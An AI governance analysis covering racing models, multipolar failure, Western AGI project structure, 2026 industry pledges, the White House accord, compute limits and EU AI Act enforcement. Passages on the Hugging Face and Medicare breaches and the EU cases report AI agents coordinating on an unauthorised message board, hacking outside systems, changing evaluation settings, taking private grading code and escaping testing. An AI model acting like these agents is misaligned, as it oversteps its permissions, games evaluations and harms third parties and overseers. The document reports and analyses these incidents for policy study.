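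Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Importance of skill and enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| | Its own | 67% | 83% |
| | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
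| | Its own | 56% | 72% |
| | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |
| μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| | Its own | 3% | 1.3% |
| | Everyone's | 10% | 22% |

The risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more. It is higher when teams know about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so it takes more care.

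More teams usually mean more risk, but the table contains an exception. With μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In this case, teams cut corners only if their capability is below a threshold, which rises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. Each team is therefore more likely to cut corners when there are five. But the most capable team always wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 9% with two teams and 7.8% with five, and the winner is also likely to be closer to the threshold when there are five.

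The exception is narrow. With *e* = 1 instead of 0.5, the same increase from two teams to five raises the risk from 5% to 17%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

### Comparing the model with 2026

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now know much more, and anyone can look up a rival's benchmark scores soon after it releases a model. For released models, the closest case is therefore the one in which everyone knows every team's capability, and in that case more teams always increase the risk. Unreleased models are closer to the case of private knowledge. By this reasoning, publishing how far ahead each company is could make the race more dangerous. The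 same might not be true of publishing how careful each company is, because the formulas cover only knowledge of capability, and companies that could check one another's precautions would find it easier to agree on them.

The model's assumption of one winner fits less well. The five large American developers have been close together through several generations of models, and each generation can cause smaller accidents that frighten people before a larger one happens. The model doesn't include such warnings. It also leaves out customers, who don't want an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Some safety work probably pays for itself, but the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down by the same amount.

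Two other assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another, though an American developer may fear a Chinese success far more than an American one. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk remains after their precautions. But Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that the people who lead AI companies tend to be those who believe in the benefits of building advanced AI, so they may underestimate the risk. A developer that thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size will take fewer precautions than the formulas predict.

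The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for real companies. The more useful result is that a follower can increase the risk just by being close to the leader, even if it builds nothing dangerous itself. A follower matters more when its lag is small and when the leader would mind losing to it more.

### Harm from competition between automated firms

In the racing model, one team's AI causes the disaster. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI system being the main cause.

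His central story is the "production web". Competing technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster, and those that don't fall behind, so nearly every industry automates. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing. Within a few years, most of them have no human workers. These firms are roughly trying to maximise production, but their real objectives come from training and nobody can tell what they are.

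At first, people benefit from very cheap goods. That makes it hard to win a case against the firms, because harm to consumers is the main test in American competition law. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need to audit them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms no longer serve human interests, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

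Critch then changes the details. Engineers can lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks can automate instead of being left behind. In a faster version, trading software released on the first day controls much of the economy within a year. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure rewards whichever firm gives up human control next. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues even if different actors carry out its steps. Critch's account is a more detailed version of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk.

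If Critch is right, making one firm's AI safe would achieve little, since a less careful competitor could take its place. He thinks people need to work on both the individual systems and the competition between them, for example by reducing the pressure to produce and helping firms cooperate. Competition authorities and financial regulators would then matter, even though they don't develop AI.

The weakest part of the story is the step from automation to disaster. A fully automated firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would presumably stop before it used up their drinking water. Critch's firms don't stop, because their objectives are slightly wrong and nobody can correct them, so the disaster is partly due to ordinary loss of control. Still, the errors could be small enough that no firm would notice them in its own system, and only their combined effect would be deadly.

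Competition between countries also limits how much governments can help. In the version where banks adapt, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. A small state could therefore have a large effect by hosting firms that other states want to restrain, while a strict state acting alone would achieve little.

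### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether to put all Western AGI development into one project, which might seem a way to avoid the trouble caused by racing and competition. It finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would be harmful on balance.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit might be smaller than it looks, because government could regulate several companies instead, and teams inside one project can also race. Competition can improve safety when companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell to customers who can tell which product is safer.

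Pooling all Western computing power in one project could lengthen the American lead over China, which would allow the project to slow down later, when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project that existed to beat China.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack it.

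Forethought worries most that a single project could gain too much power. The project would face no Western rival with the skill to notice and expose malpractice, such as training the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it. A law could require outside checks and fair access, but a project that had become powerful enough might ignore the law, whereas it would find it harder to get rid of five independent competitors.

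*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds other dangers of having a single project. Any accident or theft would happen where all the capability is. A rival state that expects the project to take over the world might attack first. A single organisation would also probably spend less than a whole industry on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), so a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool it.

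The essay supports the last point by noting that the public often finds problems in a released model that extensive testing missed. That is true, but by then the model is already in use, and if it is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it. Rivals sometimes test each other's models, as Anthropic did with the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But they can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, and the most dangerous systems are likely to be used internally first.

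The essay also lists the dangers of having many developers, including the spread of biological and hacking capabilities and repeated attempts by individual developers to take over. It suggests that AI agents with readable code could help people trust each other's commitments, because each side could check in advance what the other's agent will do. This might make it easier to escape a race, but so far it is only a research idea. The essay concludes only that a world with several developers may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

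Another reason to want several projects is that one of them might get alignment right. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 30% chance of building a well-aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, compared with 30% for a single project, but the chance that all five succeed is only 0.2%. Several projects are therefore better if one good system can protect everyone from the bad ones, and much worse if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe. The same distinction between best effort and weakest effort applies to misuse. Real projects share methods and staff, however, so their outcomes would be far from independent.

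The dispute therefore depends on whether defence against a powerful misaligned system is possible, which nobody knows. People who mainly fear a dictatorship have good reason to prefer several projects, while people who think a single misaligned system could kill everyone, and that no other system could stop it, have good reason to prefer as few projects as possible.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

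In 2026, OpenAI's agents provided two small-scale examples of loss of control. In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

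Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an incident on 19 July in which five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

Preventing this required no agreement between companies, because OpenAI ran the evaluation and could have isolated the agents better. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, sued the company on 16 November. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*,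 November 2026). The developer, its staff, and the courts and regulators of one American state are best placed to prevent a repeat, much as in the one-leader case.

The break-in also weakens the hope that several AI systems will keep each other in check. Hundreds of agents from the same company cooperated instead. Agents from rival companies might be less likely to cooperate because their training would differ, but the incident provides no evidence either way.

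The other breach shows how harm can reach a country without a frontier developer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

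Australia could have secured the portal better, but it had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested or supervised its agents. It also depended on an American company to find out what had happened. A duty to tell affected governments quickly would have helped, and such a duty is easy to negotiate because there are few developers. If the five large American developers accepted it, every country would benefit, including those with no influence over the agreement. If there had been fifty developers, Australia would first have had to work out whose agent was involved.

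Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Other developers may have had incidents and disclosed fewer of them, so this doesn't show that OpenAI is the least careful developer.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their explanation of why companies don't slow down by themselves is the same as in the racing model: each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so even people near the top of these companies don't think they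 can just decide to stop racing.

The companies' leaders followed on 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

The small number of companies almost certainly made this easier. Four chief executives can respond to one another within a day, and each can see whether the others have joined. If forty companies had to move together, most would probably wait for somebody else. But even companies that readily agree everyone should slow down may be unwilling to go first.

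According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In terms of the racing model, these evaluators could show each company how careful its rivals are. They could also learn how far ahead those rivals are, so it matters which findings they publish.

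Amodei also wants democratic governments to help the leading companies set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress. For agreements with authoritarian governments, he described three levels of difficulty:

1. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one is to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, possibly through a global standards body.
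3. The hardest is a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

He thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties. One likely reason is that inspectors can count missiles, but a company can speed up its research by changing software.

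A slowdown also needs the consent of many people besides the four companies' leaders. ABC News lists investors' hopes of profit, President Trump's opposition and competition with China among the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its sale. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this speedup began long before the declarations, so it doesn't settle whether a slowdown will happen.

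### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the four companies' declarations, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

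The companies reached an agreement in 17 days, which few industries with hundreds of firms could have done. Their small number and shared nationality both helped. One president invited the heads of six American companies to meet, and the signatories include all five large American developers and one of their main chip suppliers.

The companies agreed to the part that burdens them least. An auditor might delay a project by a few weeks, while a limit on progress, which the accord doesn't contain, could make a company lose its lead. Amodei called the accord only "a start", but Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the problem as solved. The outcome fits Byrnes's guess that many developers could agree to a low alignment tax but probably not to a high one.

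*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If a company misses these dates, or releases a model despite a serious problem found by its auditor, the White House will have to decide whether a moral obligation is enough.

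No company from China or a middle power signed. An American developer that feared losing to Moonshot or DeepSeek would still have that fear after signing. Since Chinese models are only three to ten months behind, depending on the test, a promise by American companies to slow down for a year would require Chinese developers, and therefore the Chinese government, to agree too. The White House could bring six companies together, but it has no similar power over Chinese ones.

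### Why restraint gets harder as chips and developers spread

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they later decided they had to. He assumes an agreement under which states ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Each state must be able to check that the others comply.

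This is feasible only while dangerous models need a great deal of computing power and few organisations have it. For the same reason, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, which is fewer than make any of the goods covered by nuclear export rules. Belfield warned that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken this argument.

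Better algorithms are the harder problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10^26 operations to train, or about 36,000 H100 chips running for 80 days. Two years later, training it in the same time would take about 4,000 chips at the slow rate and ten at the fast rate. Inspectors could probably find 4,000 chips but not ten. At the fast rate, the developers that matter would therefore include any competent group with a server room.

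It is also easier to prevent people from training a model than from using it, because a company may need tens of thousands of chips to train one that runs on a few. Once the model exists, no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks a successful agreement has to prevent people from training such a model.

He classes some changes as almost impossible to reverse, including new algorithms and the creation and release of dangerous models. Others are difficult but possible to reverse, such as the spread of chips or of training methods that work across many small sites. He considers the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections reversible. This suggests that a government with limited time should worry more about the release of a dangerous open-weight model than about losing one vote on AI regulation.

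The number of states also matters. Because the United States and China lead in both AI and world politics, Barnett thinks they could negotiate an agreement and bring in their allies. An agreement would have to satisfy more governments if AI development spread to more countries, or if fewer countries followed either power. If each pair of states needed its own inspection arrangement, two states would need one and ten would need 45. A shared inspectorate would reduce that number, though all ten states would still have to trust it.

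Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was catastrophe. A war between the United States and China would rule out such an agreement.

He recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from a few large data centres instead, which would keep the chips easy to find. A middle power that followed this advice would make an international agreement easier to enforce, but it would also give up chips of its own, which may be one of the few things that would make the United States and China consult it about the terms.

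## Testing whether a region's market rules reach foreign developers

A government with no frontier developer at home can still set conditions for selling AI to its citizens. Those conditions may spread abroad through the Brussels effect, the first route on Aird's list. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a 2022 forum post, calls the effect de facto when companies follow EU rules even where they don't have to, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own laws.

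### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the effect its name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules without treaties or other countries' cooperation, but only under certain conditions. There are five, and all of them have to hold:

1. Market size: companies would lose more by leaving the market than by obeying the rules.
2. Regulatory capacity: the government has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce them.
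3. Will to regulate: the government wants strict rules.
4. Targets that cannot leave: the rules protect people who stay where they are, such as consumers, so companies can't escape by moving.
5. Products that cannot be split by market: making a separate version for the strict market costs more than applying its rules everywhere.

Microsoft applied the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to its services worldwide. A tax on share trading would be harder to extend abroad, because traders can move to an exchange elsewhere.

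The test applies to any region, not just Europe, and a region must meet every condition to pass. A small, rich country with an excellent regulator fails because its market is too small, and a huge market fails if its government is unwilling to impose strict rules.

### A slow and a fast takeoff

An EA Forum post from January 2022 applied the five conditions to two imagined futures. In the slow one, private companies improve AI step by step. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for a sudden payoff, and the winner takes nearly everything.

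| Condition | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Met: companies won't give up the EU market to avoid its rules | Not met: winning is worth more than the EU market |
| Regulatory capacity | Met: governing the single market is what EU institutions do best | Not met: member states block rules that hurt their national interests, and EU diplomacy can't change a race between other powers |
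| Will to regulate | Met | Met |
| Targets that cannot leave | Met: few would leave the EU just to use AI that breaks its rules | Not met: developers move away, or lose to those that do |
| Products that cannot be split | Met: one compliant version is cheaper | Met |

A commenter expected that company leaders and shareholders would grow worried about controlling AI and might accept even costly rules. The writer agreed that a fast takeoff doesn't imply everything in the fast scenario. The writer had combined the assumptions to get two clearly different cases, and a better analysis would go through all the combinations.

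The table leaves out some combinations, including the one at the end of 2026, when progress is fast but private companies still lead it and need customers. Whether the market-size condition holds depends less on the speed of progress than on how much a company thinks it would lose by falling behind.

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the EU, and a new rule would delay its next model by a month. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion. If the delay costs the developer $1 billion, it will obey. If the delay costs $5 billion, it would rather pay the fine, but it will obey if the EU threatens to shut it out of the market. If the developer thinks the month will decide which developer wins, and values that month at $20 billion, neither threat will work.

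A fast takeoff therefore weakens EU rules mainly when a small lead is enough to win. If ideas spread quickly and nobody can win outright, developers still have good reason to stay in Europe. The commenter's prediction has partly come true, since the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September.

### The EU's powers and staff

The EU has about 450 million people and in 2022 produced about 16% of world output, adjusted for price differences, nearly the same share as the United States or China. For American developers, it easily passes the test of market size. Chinese companies earn less there, so EU rules put less pressure on them. Even if the EU bans an open-weight model, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

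Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules on any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, using outside experts and getting access to source code if necessary, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

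The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A company can also be fined just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. California's threshold is ten times as high. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is above the Act's threshold and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below it, although the Commission can add models that fall short of it.

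These are strong powers for a small office. Of the office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

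### Willingness to enforce

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and says that it may use its new powers when these discussions aren't enough. Most of the relevant companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign can expect more information requests and must show another way that they comply with the Act.

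The EU has also postponed important parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for those built into regulated products. High-risk systems are ones whose use can seriously affect people, for example in hiring. But the powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, came into force on time.

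The Commission used them within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

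The first serious test concerns the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model escaped onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

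*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations may open in December or January. Officially, the European Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have broken the rules by failing to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal research.

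If the lawyers are right, the EU has much less influence over loss of control than its fines suggest, because a company that uses a dangerous model only internally has nothing to withdraw from the European market. The condition that targets cannot leave would then hold for commercial products but not for internal models.

An investigation could also take a long time to change anything. The Commission opened its first cases against large online platforms within months of gaining powers under another law, the Digital Services Act, but none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still mattered, because they made companies take the law more seriously. The AI Act allows a faster outcome. For example, if OpenAI offered to isolate its test agents better, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

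### Whether companies can comply only in Europe

The dispute over the fifth condition is about which parts of AI safety can differ from one country to another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides.

Christoph argues that AI companies can limit compliance to Europe more easily than they could under the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and once they had, they had no reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. With AI, they can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and documents. This is cheap because most of the cost is in building the model. He makes an exception for frontier models because EU rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves.

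Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the code of practice already apply to the model and not just to the products built on it. Adapting a model for each market would cost so much that the code's signatories will follow it worldwide.

Both can be right, because they are talking about different duties.

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Writing documents for regulators | Yes |
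| Filtering dangerous requests to an online service | Yes, by checking the user's location |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Mostly |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | No, the results are about the same model everywhere |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | No, a thief needs only one badly protected copy |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training a second version |

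Developers can make more than one version of a model when they have a reason to, though it is expensive. Moonshot, for example, reported results for a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the company's cuts to hacking material.

The measures that are hardest to limit to Europe are also the most useful against theft and loss of control. But they burden developers more than paperwork does, so developers have more reason to fight them. A rule could therefore pass the fifth test and still fail because the EU isn't willing to enforce it.

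Paperwork required by one region can also spread to others if it is useful there. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, points out that a company can write its safety reports for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also accept. The details need to be settled early, because companies are already building their own compliance systems, which will become expensive to change.

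### How the 2022 forecast has fared

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* lists Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) among the first to ask whether the AI Act would have a Brussels effect. They tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of the EU's rules. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies selling high-risk systems.

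We can't yet judge their most confident prediction, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Several of the largest American developers signed the code of practice, which fits the de facto effect, but many of them already had safety policies. Confirming the forecast would require evidence that they changed something outside Europe because of the code.

The de jure effect has been weaker for frontier AI. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, those outside the EU borrowed its approach to high-risk uses much more often than its approach to general-purpose models. None adopted the general-purpose category by name. South Korea came closest, with a law that also uses a training compute threshold. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be among the most advanced and pose a serious risk. Epoch AI speculatively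 estimates that GPT-5's training compute falls between the two thresholds.

Almada and Radu (2023), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected some Brussels effect but warned that the AI Act could also reduce the global reach of EU policy. This could happen, for example, if other governments copy the EU's categories but leave out the parts that matter most for safety.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) that people concerned about AI safety should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers. He doesn't accept that rules for entering a market are separate from rules for developing AI, because if a company needs the market and can't build a separate product for it, the rules affect how it builds AI everywhere. He therefore more or less accepts Bradford's fifth condition, but he doubts whether governments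 will enforce such rules when the United States objects.

He thinks the AI Act is unpopular, slow and based on assumptions from 2023. He makes an exception for the safety chapter of the code of practice, which he considers very effective at implementing the rules. But he expects developers to ask the US government for help as soon as a requirement becomes a serious burden, and European governments would then have to fear retaliation. The main benefit left would be greater transparency, and he doubts this adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

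Leicht is even more pessimistic about treaties. He sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, whatever the United Nations says. Two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht admires their honesty about what it would take to force the United States to change course, but thinks the plan is impossible to carry out.

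He also explains why the GDPR worked and why a similar strategy might not work again. Rules for foreign companies spread most easily when officials can negotiate them quietly and companies get used to them before politicians notice. AI is now politically important, and the US government is watching closely for foreign rules that affect American companies.

Leicht thinks that trying and failing to reach foreign developers through market rules does harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. Middle-power governments are reluctant to take advice from people who seem to put a global mission ahead of the national interest. For example, safety advocates have mostly hesitated to support building more European computing power, because it might add another competitor to the AI race. The limited number of safety advocates then have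 less influence over policies that could succeed.

He would rather have them help middle powers prepare for AI's effects. This includes defending against misuse, protecting workers and tax revenue if income moves to American AI companies, and preventing conflicts between states that gain access to AI at different speeds. He thinks a richer, stronger middle power might eventually influence AI development again, but it would have to pursue its own interests first.

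### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues tested part of this argument by reading the rules. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in nineteen countries, including Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, and in the EU. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing AI, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a search found no rule, so that readers could tell a missing rule from one that nobody had looked for.

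Researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Rules about testing were weaker still, with only 6 of the 136 provisions in binding law. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The only possible exception is South Korea, whose Article 30 appears as such a requirement in the detailed findings.

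Most of the rules concern deployment, such as how banks, courts, online platforms or government departments use AI. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends. Their results also support his view that foreign laws place few direct constraints on American developers. Britain's 12 binding provisions, for example, put no duty on developers of general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and can't order the companies to change anything.

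The results don't show that binding rules would fail. How developers behave in a country that has never required them to test their models is little evidence of whether they would obey such a requirement. The study also can't show whether safety advocates have lost credibility, or whether the EU will give way to American pressure. Leicht wrote that substantial enforcement seemed unrealistic once it became burdensome, and the AI Office hasn't yet imposed a heavy burden on anyone. If the office makes OpenAI or Anthropic change how they test models, that would be good evidence against his view, while dropping the cases after American threats would be good evidence for it.

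Governing deployment also can't make a developer report what its agents have done, which was part of Australia's problem after the Medicare breach. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to report serious incidents.

But rules for users can be stronger than they look. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that isn't formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Counting only binding laws therefore understates what some governments can do, especially with companies they already supervise or buy from.

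The sample wasn't random, and the study excluded military rules. Schwab and colleagues also based their four subjects partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they might under another framework. But that choice is unlikely to explain why so few binding rules apply to developers, because many of the documents they read used the same ideas without making them compulsory.

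### Copying, norms and testing grounds

A region can also influence other countries more slowly, by passing laws they copy, making recommendations that change what people expect, or showing which rules work.

The EU's AI Act influenced an AI bill in Chile but hasn't changed what Chilean companies have to do. The government introduced the bill in 2024, and an expert described a later version as closely modelled on the AI Act. Companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed that version at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. Two Chilean experts expected the bill to go no further in its current form.

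Norms also changed in Chile, where the consumer protection agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell users that they are AI, according to one expert the researchers interviewed. This suggests that a recommendation can work without a law, at least when it is cheap to follow. It doesn't show that a recommendation would work across borders, or for something as expensive as delaying a new model.

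The EU's laws provide the clearest test of whether a region's market rules reach foreign developers. The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities, some of which have had too few staff or applied it inconsistently. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself supervises and fines the developers of general-purpose models, which avoids this problem. Other governments could learn from the GDPR and avoid the same mistake.

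Regulators elsewhere could also learn from the AI Office's first investigations, though so far they have only a few months of experience to draw on. The EU belongs to a network with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others that is developing shared ways to test advanced AI. Christoph thinks regulators elsewhere could build on the information the EU collects, if it proves useful.

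### When three to six months is all there is

All these routes take time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. In a 2022 forum discussion about the EU's relevance, one participant argued that the EU might respond too slowly if AI suddenly became much more capable. Its 27 member states have to agree on many decisions, and its central budget was about 1.5% of its economic output, compared with about 20% for the US federal government. The EU also has no equivalent to a US president's executive order.

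The writer who started the discussion agreed that the United States would have a considerable advantage if governments had to act within three to six months. That advantage would shrink over longer periods because lasting rules usually need legislation. In the writer's view, Congress had been deadlocked for twelve years, while the EU had passed technology laws with relative ease.

Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. The White House reached its accord within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, while the Commission sent its detailed questions in October and had not opened a formal investigation by early December. But the accord is voluntary, whereas the Commission can fine companies and order them to withdraw models.

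The EU doesn't need to pass a new law in a crisis if it already has the necessary powers. The same writer hoped that an agency would have spent years inspecting AI developers before the crisis. The AI Office has had the power to inspect them for only four months. The office could act quickly against a model already on sale if its staff knew the model was dangerous. They would find it much harder to inspect a model still inside an American company, particularly if the courts agree that the Act doesn't cover research.

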